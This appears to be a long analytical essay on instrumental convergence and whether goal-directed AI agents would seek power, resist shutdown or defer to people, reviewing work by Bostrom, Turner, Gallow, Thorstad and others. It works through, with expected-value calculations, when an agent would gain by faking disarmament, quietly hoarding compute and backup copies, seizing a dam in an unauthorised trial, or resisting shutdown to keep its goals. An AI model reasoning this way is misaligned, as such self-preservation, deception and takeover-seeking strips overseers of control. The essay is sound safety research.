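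p × (W − D) > (1 − p) × (D − L) + c

The left side is what the agent can expect to gain by improving on its best alternative. The right side is what it can expect to lose through failure, plus what it loses just by trying. For the button-presser, W − D is at most 0.001. If a failed attempt would release the button for good, the agent needs at least a 99.9% chance of success. If it would lose more than 0.001 just by trying, the attempt isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith makes a similar objection to Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to check that it has made a paperclip. The plan is much less appealing if there is even a 1% chance that people will respond by shutting the AI down and destroying its only paperclip.

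The reply is stronger when failing would leave the agent no worse off. D − L is then 0, and if c is also 0, the agent should try however poor its chances are. A nearly satisfied agent might therefore avoid open rebellion but quietly collect spare parts, backup copies and computing time that nobody would miss. Wanting to remove a last small risk is a much better reason to gather power in safe ways than to fight for control.

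Thornley and MacAskill consider a harder case, in which their cautious agent cares a great deal about avoiding catastrophes (outcomes with extremely low utility) and a successful takeover would reduce the risk of catastrophe towards zero. They answer that the agent cares almost as much about making a catastrophe less severe as about preventing it. If the agent wants paperclips, for example, the catastrophe might be a future with none, and the agent could avoid most of the loss by spending a small payment on paperclips now.

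In a simplified version of the argument, r is the chance of a catastrophe. An attempted takeover prevents it with probability p, leaving a risk of r × (1 − p). If the agent cooperates instead, people pay it with probability q, and it uses the money in advance to make the catastrophe less severe. The risk of a catastrophe at full severity is then r × (1 − q). The agent should cooperate if payment is more likely than a successful takeover (q > p), even though only a takeover could lower the chance of a catastrophe.

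This answer works only if a small payment can buy most of what the agent cares about. If an agent wanted one particular statue to last forever, buying copies would not make up for the statue's destruction. Such an agent might care little about wealth and still have a strong reason to seek control over anything that threatened the statue.

### Giving up power to gain cooperation

The value of the best alternative can also depend on how other people respond to the agent's power. Suppose an agent has the means to seize control. If it keeps them, others will refuse to cooperate, and it will have a 30% chance of winning an outcome worth 1 and otherwise get 0. If it visibly gives them up, others will help it secure an outcome worth 0.7. Keeping the means has an expected value of only 0.3, so the agent should give them up. Keeping them would be better only if its chance of winning were above 70%.

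An extra option normally can't hurt an outcome-maximising agent, because the agent can decline to use it. In this game the option hurts the agent because other people can see it and have no reason to believe that the agent will leave it unused. Tarsney's theorems still hold, since an agent that keeps its means of seizing control can't get every lottery that it could get by giving them up. But the game shows that adding to an agent's abilities does not always give it more power over outcomes.

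The agent might do even better by pretending to give up the means. Suppose pretending is worth 0.9 if nobody finds out and 0.3 if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is d, its expected value is 0.9 − 0.6d, which is more than 0.7 only if d is below one third. People who want an agent to disarm therefore need a good way to check that it has.

An agent can also gain trust by changing its goals. Bostrom mentioned this possibility, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explores when it would be worthwhile. In the paper's story, an AI of roughly human intelligence wants only paperclips. Its programmers fear it will one day turn them into paperclips, and they ask what it can do to reassure them. A promise would be useless, because the AI would have no reason to keep it once it no longer feared being switched off. So the AI rewrites its goals to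 give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. It considers faking the change but decides the risk of getting caught is too high.

Suppose the AI would make 100 tonnes of paperclips with its original goals, but there is a 90% chance that the programmers would switch it off before it made any. Its expected output is then 10 tonnes. With new goals it would make only 50 tonnes, but the chance of a shutdown would fall to 10%, so its expected output would rise to 45 tonnes. Changing its goals is therefore the better choice by the AI's original goals. It could not do as well by keeping those goals and pretending to have new ones, because the programmers are responding to the goals themselves.

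Miller and colleagues identify three conditions for an agent to change its own goals. The agent must expect the change to be an improvement by its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least in part. They conclude that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in the universe would probably not change its goals, since it would have nobody to reassure. The exception is therefore least likely to apply to the kind of agent the classic arguments describe.

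Becoming trustworthy is not always wise either. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. An AI that could not lie would announce that the castle was strong whenever it was, so an attacker who heard nothing would know it was weak. If the three results are worth 10, 0 and 8 to the AI, an AI that cannot lie gets 5 on average, while one known to lie gets 8 because the attacker always stays unsure.

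A change of goals can also lead to further changes that are bad by the agent's original goals. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts both goals. They then meet a powerful AI that wants as many thumbtacks and as few paperclips as possible, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If surrender would produce enough extra thumbtacks, both may agree to it, and the original paperclip maximiser will end up trying to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximiser could guard against this by refusing any later change that would be bad by its original goals. But its allies would trust it less if it could easily drop the goals it had adopted from them.

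The first story shows that convergent aims can conflict. Keeping final goals unchanged is one of Bostrom's five convergent values, but the paperclip AI gives up its old goals so that it can survive and become more intelligent. It later becomes superintelligent and consumes the resources of nearby galaxies. Miller and colleagues write that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

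### When power comes at someone else's expense

An agent has more need to reassure others if the power it wants would come at their expense. In Tarsney's example, deferential friends ordering a pizza have no such conflict, but he leaves open when most goals would give an agent reason to take power from somebody else.

Turner describes a case in which an outcome-maximising agent would have no reason to seek power over people. A universe has two halves that can't affect each other, with people in one half and an AI in the other. The AI's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the two halves. Since nothing the AI does can change the people's half, that half adds the same amount to the value of every plan. On the usual approach of judging actions by their effects, the AI therefore gains nothing by seeking power over people.

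The separation removes the AI's reason to disempower people, but the AI still has reason to seek power. It could gather every resource in its own half, and it might use that half very badly if its designers had given it the wrong goals. Turner concludes that the danger power-seeking poses to people depends on the environment as well as the agent's goals.

People and AIs on the same planet would compete for at least some of the same land, energy and materials. This competition gives an AI more to gain by taking control, but it also gives others a reason to resist, which lowers the AI's chance of success and makes failure worse. Tarsney notes that when many agents have comparable strength, pursuing power can also rule out other good things, such as "a quiet, carefree, private life".

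Agents may do better by dividing resources than by fighting over them. Suppose two agents both want resources worth 1 in total, and a war would destroy a fifth of them. If the agents are equally strong, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. But if one has an 80% chance of winning, it can expect 0.64 from a war and will reject an even split. Its rival can expect only 0.16, so both would gain if the stronger agent took, say, 0.7 and left the other 0.3. Each agent therefore has reason to become stronger before they negotiate, even if neither intends to fight.

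## The case that convergence on power has not been shown

An agent may turn down a bid for power because the odds are poor or the alternatives are good. Several philosophers raise a more basic doubt, about whether anyone has shown a general tendency to seek power. They think the arguments for convergence either establish too little or rely on unstated assumptions about the agent's goals. They do not claim to have proved that capable agents would leave control to others. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model at different stages of training, concludes that such critiques "do not dissolve the safety concern, but they change the empirical burden".

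Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money, quite apart from the risk of failure. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would pursue such things anyway, since it could get them with far fewer drawbacks. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply is only partly convincing, because an agent's chance of success depends largely on its abilities, even though how much it minds a month of work depends on its desires.

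### Goals drawn at random

To test the convergence thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random. He gives each world, or way things might turn out, a number D(W) for how well it would satisfy her. He assumes that this number has the same expected value for every world, that it is as likely to be a given distance above that value as below it, and that knowing how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help predict how much she likes the others.

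His Proposition 3 says that when Sia compares any two acts with different expected consequences, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. The difference between their expected utilities is

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ (P_A(W) − P_B(W)) × D(W)

Suppose some set of desires makes A better than B. If we reflect the value of every world about the average, so that a world 3 points above it moves to 3 points below, B becomes better than A by the same amount. The assumptions make the reflected desires just as likely as the originals, so A and B are equally likely to be the better option.

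Suppose the airline passenger can only stay seated or try to fly to Boise. An agent with randomly drawn desires would have a 50% chance of preferring each option, however badly it flies. The earlier calculation gave about a 51% chance of taking the controls only because the agent could also use them to crash on purpose. The proposition therefore counts against a general tendency to take control, without supporting a general tendency to leave it alone. The real passenger stays seated because she has a particular desire, to survive, rather than a randomly drawn one.

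Proposition 3 also treats the consequences of each act as fixed, whereas power is useful mainly for what it lets an agent choose later. When Gallow considers choices among more than two acts and decisions with several stages, he finds that random desires do favour some acts over others.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this with

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

which is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results and 0.5 for an act with four. His Proposition 4 adds the assumption that all the numbers come from the same normal distribution. If Sia must choose among these three acts, and no two of them can lead to the same world, her chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The value of an act with four possible results is an average of four numbers, which will usually be middling. A single number is more often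 extreme, so the act with a certain result is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or inventing technology generally leaves less to chance. Sia might leave more to chance by making herself more intelligent, because she can't predict what she would choose afterwards. A plan to eliminate humanity might depend on how people responded, which would be hard to foresee. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to say either.

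His Proposition 5 is less reassuring. If Sia has n acts to choose from, and no two can lead to the same world, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one. If she has three acts and one is an attempt to take over, the chance that she chooses it is at least 25%. With ten acts, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.2%, though the true figure could be much higher.

### More choices do not guarantee survival

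Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between a and b. She can choose with her present desires, or first adopt new ones that would make her choose a. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever she prefers of "a with my old desires" and "b with my old desires". If she changes them, she gets "a with my new desires". When the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires gives her the best of the three with probability 2/3.

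This supports one item on Bostrom's list, and Gallow accepts that Sia might resist being shut down to have her desires changed. He doubts that this would usually lead her to attack people. Depending on what she wanted, people might threaten some of her desires and help her satisfy others.

The third bias is towards having more choices later. In an example Gallow calls "Take or Wait", Sia sees one prize a day and can take it or wait for the next. The game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, she will take the first only if it is her favourite, so there is a 90% chance she will wait.

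A defender of convergence could say that this is what power means, since waiting lets Sia bring about nine outcomes and taking the prize gives her only one. Gallow answers with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can end the game safely or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, up to a limit of nine rounds. She has ten plans, from playing no rounds to playing all nine if she lives that long. If all ten plans are equally likely, there is a 90% chance that her plan begins with pulling the trigger, even though playing all nine rounds would leave her only a 19% chance of survival. A bias towards acts that may lead to more choices is therefore not a bias towards staying alive.

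Gallow adds that getting rid of people could leave Sia with fewer choices to make, because other agents often force decisions on her. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but does not show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

### Whether the act itself matters

The roulette result depends on what Sia's desires can be about. Gallow mostly studies "grand world" decisions, in which no world can result from more than one act. Sia can then care about which act she performs as well as what it leads to. In a "small world" decision, different acts can lead to the same result. Suppose Sia has, for every possible result, an act certain to bring it about, and one more act that leaves the result to chance. If she cares only about results, leaving the result to chance can never be better than all the other acts, because one of them is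 certain to bring about her favourite result. In a grand world decision, she might prefer to leave it to chance because she enjoys not knowing what will happen.

Tarsney gives utilities to final outcomes, which different acts can share. On this approach, the choice about changing desires has only two outcomes, a and b. Half of random agents prefer b and will keep their desires. The other half prefer a and are indifferent between keeping and changing their desires, so if they toss a coin, 75% of all agents keep their desires. That is close to Gallow's 2/3, but the models differ more in whether any agents prefer to change. A third of Gallow's agents do, and they might give something up to change their desires. None of Tarsney's agents would give anything up, because they can get either outcome without changing their desires.

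The roulette game has a very different result if only outcomes matter. Suppose that a living agent can bring about any of nine outcomes, however many rounds it has played, and that death is the tenth outcome. We draw a value for each of the ten at random. Pulling the trigger helps only an agent that prefers death to all nine others, and the chance of that is 10%. The other 90% take the safe option at once. Adding these nine outcomes to Gallow's version would not change his result if every plan were still equally likely, because "paperclips after no rounds" and "paperclips after one round" would count as different worlds with unrelated values.

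Tarsney's approach fits an outcome-maximising agent better. Gallow defends grand worlds by noting that an agent calculating digits of pi might not want to stop in order to turn people into something more useful. But the lost time would mean fewer digits in the final outcome, which already counts against the plan. We need grand worlds only if the agent also likes or dislikes the act for its own sake.

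As Gallow rightly says, two acts in real life rarely lead to exactly the same result, but an agent with a recognisable goal usually gives similar values to similar results. An agent that wants paperclips values a thousand made on Monday about as much as a thousand made on Tuesday. Gallow's third assumption rules this out, because under it, Sia liking one of these worlds is no evidence that she likes the other. Most sets of desires sampled this way would look like long lists of unrelated likes and dislikes. The orthogonality thesis allows an intelligent agent to have such desires, but it gives no reason to expect them.

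Gallow also warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without any downside, it is bound to be useful, but so are birthday candles with no downside, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will hoard them. He adds that having more options can have downsides, such as the time it takes to choose and the resentment of people with fewer options. Tarsney replies that his own definition does not depend on any particular agent's ends. His results also show that some agents would make a sacrifice or take a risk to gain power, which doesn't follow from saying that power is useful when it has no downside.

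### Easy and hard to please

Tarsney's own Proposition 5 limits what convergence can predict. Suppose a lottery with one ticket for each of ten destinations will decide where an agent goes. Before the draw, the agent can either remove one destination or give one destination three tickets instead of one. Both are kinds of power, and which is worth more depends on the agent.

An easy-to-please agent values nine of the destinations at 1 and the other at 0. If it removes the one it values at 0, it is certain to get a value of 1. If it adds two tickets for a destination it values at 1, one of the 12 tickets is still for the bad destination, so the expected value is 11/12, or about 0.92. A hard-to-please agent values one destination at 1 and the other nine at 0. Removing one of the nine gives it a 1/9 chance of getting the destination it wants, or about 0.11, while adding two tickets for that destination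 gives it a 3/12 chance, or 0.25.

| Agent | Remove one destination | Add two tickets for one destination |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A complete ranking by power would have to place one option above the other or rank them equal, and each of these rankings would fail to predict the choices of some population of random agents. Most agents would remove a destination if nearly everyone in the population were easy to please, but most would add tickets if nearly everyone were hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions allow both populations, because neither population favours any particular destination in advance. Gallow's assumption that values are symmetrical about the average rules out both.

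Tarsney concludes that any definition of power based on first principles alone will either leave some pairs of options unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. To do better, we need to know something about how agents get their goals. His positive results still apply where one option clearly offers more power.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks facts about training would often favour restraint. He also stresses that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

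The bank example goes further than Gallow's billionaire because it removes the risk of failure. But its agent has several goals, some of which count against the robbery, so the example doesn't show that an agent without such scruples would refrain from it.

Defenders of convergence reply that advanced AI may well lack these scruples, because nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals they intend. Thorstad answers that misalignment in this sense is not enough to establish the danger. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument works only if the AI places far too little weight on human disempowerment, or wants something else so strongly that it would accept disempowerment to get it.

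He thinks recent language models give some reason to doubt that training would go so badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, because this would cause unnecessary harm. That is evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, and it counts against the picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people mean. It is weak evidence about how an agent would act over months of work towards a goal.

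### Three objections to the counting theorems

Thorstad also examines the theorems of Turner and his colleagues, according to which most permutations of a goal favour keeping options open. He first objects that they concern the wrong claim. Turner and his colleagues argue that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. This tendency would matter a great deal if an agent were already trying to disempower humanity, because people could not easily stop it. But it gives no reason to think the agent would try, since an agent could want to stay switched on for another purpose, such as saving the whales.

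The objection is fair when applied to catastrophe, because Turner and his colleagues only conjecture that avoiding shutdown would lead agents to take resources from others. But an agent that resists being switched off is already keeping control of something people wanted to control, even if its only goal is to save whales. The theorem is therefore somewhat relevant to whether agents would defer to people, but much less relevant to whether they would take over the world.

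For his second objection, Thorstad imagines giving the agent access to Dreamland, a large network of states that it can never leave once it enters. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose a very patient agent can end up in any of 10 states outside Dreamland or 90 inside it, and we assign each state a random value. There is a 90% chance that the state it values most is in Dreamland. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, we could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

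Nobody expects this to work, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. If we treat Dreamland as a single state, the chance falls to 1 in 11. Thorstad argues that anyone who makes this reply has given up on counting states. Shutdown looks unattractive in the theorem because it is a single state, and dividing it into many similar states should not make it more attractive.

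A defender of convergence can answer that the outcomes open to a working machine differ in ways that matter to many goals, while the states of Dreamland do not. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and the argument from counting permutations was supposed to work without such a claim.

Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its goal. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but that does not mean he came close to having that goal. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most permutations would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to harm her. Similarly, an AI with some ability to learn values, trained in a reasonable environment, might be very unlikely to end up with most permutations of its goal.

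Training can rule out many goals but may leave several that fit it equally well. As *The Veto Variable* reports, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) addressed this by considering only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argued that an agent that learned one of them would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical rather than experimental, and it still has to assume that the agent learns a goal from this set and acts on it.

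### Promoting a goal and keeping it

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) examines what it means for acquiring resources to "promote" a goal. On one account, an act promotes a goal only in comparison with another act that would make success less likely. Acquiring extreme resources promotes nearly any goal compared with acquiring none, but this is a reason to expect an agent to seek them only if those are its only options, and it could usually acquire a moderate amount instead. Extreme resources are often no better than moderate ones, since someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as easily with $1 as with $1 million. On another account, an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes, and extra money doesn't make the world any more like one in which the buyer has gum.

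Bostrom's paperclip maker suggests the reply that even an agent with a modest goal can use spare resources to check its work. Other goals, such as calculating digits of pi, have no natural end. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He adds that pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways. His answer works for agents that face such difficulties, but not for one that can gather vast resources easily and safely and has a use for them.

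In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. Convergence arguments rely only on means-rationality. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips comes to want stamps instead. After the change, it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer wants paperclips. They conclude that means-rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

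In a LessWrong discussion of the timing problem, one commenter called the problem a debate over words and wrote that the agents to worry about are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Another objection was that people will probably build AIs with self-preserving preferences, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that are not. An outcome-maximising agent also has a more direct reason to keep its goal. If an agent that wants paperclips can press a button that would make it want stamps instead, it makes the choice while it still wants paperclips, and pressing the button would normally lead to fewer of them. The timing problem is more relevant to an agent whose goal lapses, or one that doesn't judge a change of goals by its consequences.

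### Goals that need time

Thorstad argues that the usual case for expecting AI to resist shutdown needs substantial additional assumptions. *The Veto Variable* sets out a version that states many of its assumptions and doesn't count goals at all. It starts from the fact that many goals take time. If an agent has to keep working until its goal is complete, someone who switches it off early will reduce what it achieves. In simplified form, its expected achievement is

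X − v × L

where X is what it would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, v is the probability that somebody does, and L is the average loss if they do. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people will switch the agent off. Over a thirty-year project, the chance of an interruption is about 26%. If the project is worth 100 and an interruption costs 50 on average, the agent can expect about 87. If Gallow's milk-deliverer needed only ten minutes, its chance of being interrupted would be about one in five million, so it would have almost nothing to gain by preventing shutdown.

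Gallow's Proposition 3 doesn't affect this argument, because the argument holds for each suitable goal separately and doesn't depend on how we draw goals. But *The Veto Variable* limits which goals and agents are suitable. The agent must be needed to do the work, so the argument doesn't cover goals that it could delegate or complete by starting a process that no longer needs it. The goal must not require people to exist and do well. The agent must expect no benefit from being corrected. That excludes the assistant in the off-switch game, which could learn about its goal from a person's decision. It also excludes an agent that is certain of its goal but expects people to catch some of its mistakes.

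The argument does not establish how many agents would meet these conditions. It shows that those that do would be better off if people were less likely to intervene but kept supplying the same resources. Whether such an agent should try to make intervention less likely depends on its break-even probability, and complying may still be its best option. *The Veto Variable* concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

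## Whether ignorance favours restraint or control

An agent can compare its chance of success with its break-even probability only if it has some idea of both. It may not know what it will need in ten years, what a machine will do under its control, or how far to trust its own judgement. One side argues that an agent facing an uncertain future should gather resources to be ready for anything, while the other argues that an agent that doesn't understand a situation should leave it alone. These arguments are about different gaps in the agent's knowledge, so both can be right.

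### Not knowing what it will need

Suppose a traveller has to buy a ticket today but won't learn until tomorrow whether she has to be in Boise or Reno, which are equally likely. Being in the right city is worth 10 to her and being in the wrong one is worth 0. A ticket to just one city is worth 5 on average, and a ticket valid for both is worth 10, so she should give up as much as 5 to keep the choice open. If she already knew she had to be in Boise, the flexible ticket would be worth no more to her than a ticket to Boise.

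The economist David Kreps studied choices of this kind, in which a person first picks a set of options and later picks one thing from it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, assumed that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, but allowed two sets together to be better than either alone. With one further condition, he showed that such a person acts as if she were unsure what she will want later:

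V(A) = Σ max U(x, s)

The sum runs over each thing s that she might turn out to want. For each s, she takes the best option x in the set A, and U(x, s) is the value of x to her, already weighted by the probability of s. The flexible ticket scores 5 for Boise plus 5 for Reno.

Suppose a traveller will need to reach one of ten equally likely cities, and reaching the right one is worth 10. A ticket to one city is worth 1 on average, while a ticket valid for all ten is worth 10. So the less an agent knows about its future needs, the more it should value things that serve many purposes, such as money, energy and computing power. This is a good argument for convergence, and it works for nearly any goal, but only if the agent learns what it needs before it chooses. If the traveller had to pick a city before she heard which was right, the flexible ticket would be worth no more than a ticket to one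 city. The flexible ticket also gives her all the flexibility she needs without any control over the plane.

In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) extended Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves in advance by limiting their options. A dieter, for instance, may choose a restaurant that serves no cake. An outcome-maximising agent would have this kind of reason to limit its options only if it expected to choose badly later.

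### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Not knowing the effects of an action can be a reason to postpone it. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest whose owner can preserve it or irreversibly clear it for farming.

Suppose that farming would bring in 60 in each of two periods. The standing forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second it has a 40% chance of being worth 200, because it turns out to contain valuable genetic material, and a 60% chance of being worth only 10. The owner will know which by then. Her three plans have these expected values:

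- Clear now: 60 + 60 = 120
- Preserve for good: 20 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 10 = 106
- Wait, then choose: 20 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60 = 136

The owner would clear the forest if she had to decide today, but she should leave it standing for now because she can wait and learn. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe the correction she needs to make as a shadow tax on development. An owner who overlooked the chance to learn would value leaving the forest alone at 106 instead of 136, so the tax is 30. Fisher and Hanemann stress that an irreversible step can still be right. If farming brought in 80 in the first period, clearing now would be worth 140, and she should not wait.

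Waiting helps her only because she will later find out what the forest is worth. If she never would, waiting would be worth 106, and she should clear the forest. Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter points out that governments that put off action on global warming avoid spending money they can't recover, but allow more warming in the meantime.

The value of waiting is also not always large. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than correctly valuing the forests' benefits to other countries. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of what people would pay on average.

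The forest owner uses her control with restraint, but she does not give it up. If somebody else owned the forest and was about to clear it, the same uncertainty would give her a reason to buy or seize it. If that person meant to preserve it and would sell it to her later, she could let them keep it until then.

She also needs to be able to clear the forest later. If the probability that she still can is s, waiting is worth 106 + 30s, which is better than clearing now only if s is above about 47%. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification under which an AI model should avoid drastic and irreversible actions because "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot". That is often true, but an agent that expected to have only one chance to take control would have less reason to wait.

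### The same agent with and without a way back

Suppose an agent could take over a dam from its operators for a year. Whatever it wants the electricity for, it thinks that, compared with leaving the operators in charge, taking over has a 40% chance of gaining it 10 units of value a month and a 60% chance of losing it 10 a month through some side effect it doesn't foresee. It would find out within a month whether it was gaining or losing.

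If it could not hand the dam back, its expected result would be

12 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10) = −24

so it should leave the operators alone. If it could hand the dam back after a month, it would lose only 10 when things went badly and could keep going when they went well:

0.4 × 120 − 0.6 × 10 = 42

The irreversible takeover makes sense only if the agent has more than a 50% chance of doing better than the operators, while a chance of about 8% is enough to justify the trial.

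More uncertainty widens the gap between the trial and the takeover. If the agent might gain 13 a month or lose 12, with the same probabilities, the takeover would still lose 24 on average, but the trial would be worth about 55. Ignorance of side effects is therefore a reason to avoid commitments, and can be a reason to run a trial. A trial is also a way to gain power, since the agent would keep the dam 40% of the time.

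The trial has to be reversible, though. If there were a 64% chance that a bad first month would lock in the losses for the whole year, the trial would no longer be worthwhile. Operators who noticed an unauthorised trial might also shut the agent out of everything else it did.

Ignorance counts against the takeover only if the agent has some reason to expect that it would do worse than the operators. An agent with no idea whether it would do better or worse might put the chances at 50% each, and the irreversible takeover would then have an expected gain of zero. One reason to expect harm is that a working dam depends on many careful adjustments, and changes made by someone who doesn't understand them will usually make it work worse. This matters to almost anyone who wants the dam's water or electricity, so this reason for restraint depends little on the agent's goal.

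### Asking when a mistake would be permanent

Sometimes an agent can't learn by trial and error because a single mistake would be catastrophic. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the extreme case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so it can't safely ignore an untried action or try one.

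Most learning algorithms with proven performance guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything. A self-driving car can't do this, because driving well after a crash doesn't undo the damage.

Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has already met. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks both approach zero over time. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The result is also relative to the mentor's performance, so the agent needs a mentor whose choices serve the agent's goal.

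An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), considers only safety and proves that asking for help can bring the total chance of catastrophe towards zero. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low average risk, because a risk of one in a thousand at each step becomes a near certainty over 10,000 steps.

Long tasks add to the danger because an agent that makes an unchecked assumption early on will build its later steps on it. If a plan relies on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that AI agents should sometimes decline to act, points out that a chatbot can correct a wrong answer, whereas an agent may already have deleted a record or sent a payment.

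### When any one of several agents can act

An agent may also be unsure how good its own judgement is. This becomes more serious when several agents could each take the same step alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents that all want the same result but make independent errors in judging how to get it. Suppose an action would be harmful, and each of five agents has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that at least one of them acts is

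1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

With twenty agents it is about 88%. None of them has to be selfish or biased, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

Auctions have a similar problem. The winner may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

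An agent can learn a lot from others' decisions not to act. Suppose an action is as likely to be good as bad, and each agent judges it correctly 90% of the time. An agent that favours the action should be 90% confident that it is good. If it learns that one equally reliable agent disagrees, its confidence should fall to 50%. If four disagree, it should fall to about 0.14%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, and suggest several ways to do so. They can share their evidence and reasoning, although this takes time, may spread dangerous information and does not always end the disagreement. They can also adjust their estimates without talking to each other. Each agent asks what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, much as a careful bidder lowers her bid. In one of the paper's models, where both the action's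 true value and the errors in judging it have a standard deviation of 1, each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four.

Alternatively, agents can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution, a vote or a single member of the group. In the example with five agents, letting one of them decide reduces the chance of a harmful action from 41% to 10%, and a majority vote reduces it to about 0.9%.

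An outcome-maximising agent needs no moral rule to follow this advice, because acting alone would on average be worse by its own standards. The agents can have any goal, but they must share it, because otherwise one agent's refusal is little evidence about what would serve another's goal. Their errors must also be at least partly independent. If five copies of one program always made the same mistakes as each other, they would act wrongly 10% of the time, and voting would not help.

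The unilateralist's curse can also favour action. If any of five agents can block a good plan, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the plan fails 41% of the time. An agent that understood this would be more reluctant to use its veto.

Some critics think the world needs more unilateral action, as the title of one reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, suggests. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that scholars in past ages may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have done some good by counteracting that deference. An agent deciding whether to take control therefore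 has to know whether its group already tends to act too readily or too rarely.

### Distrusting its own judgement

Even an agent acting alone can ask how often it has been right in similar situations, which Turner calls taking the outside view. His example is a ruler who sincerely believes that more people would be better off if he set all the rules. That kind of reasoning has led to terrible results in the past, so the ruler should not act on it, however convincing it feels.

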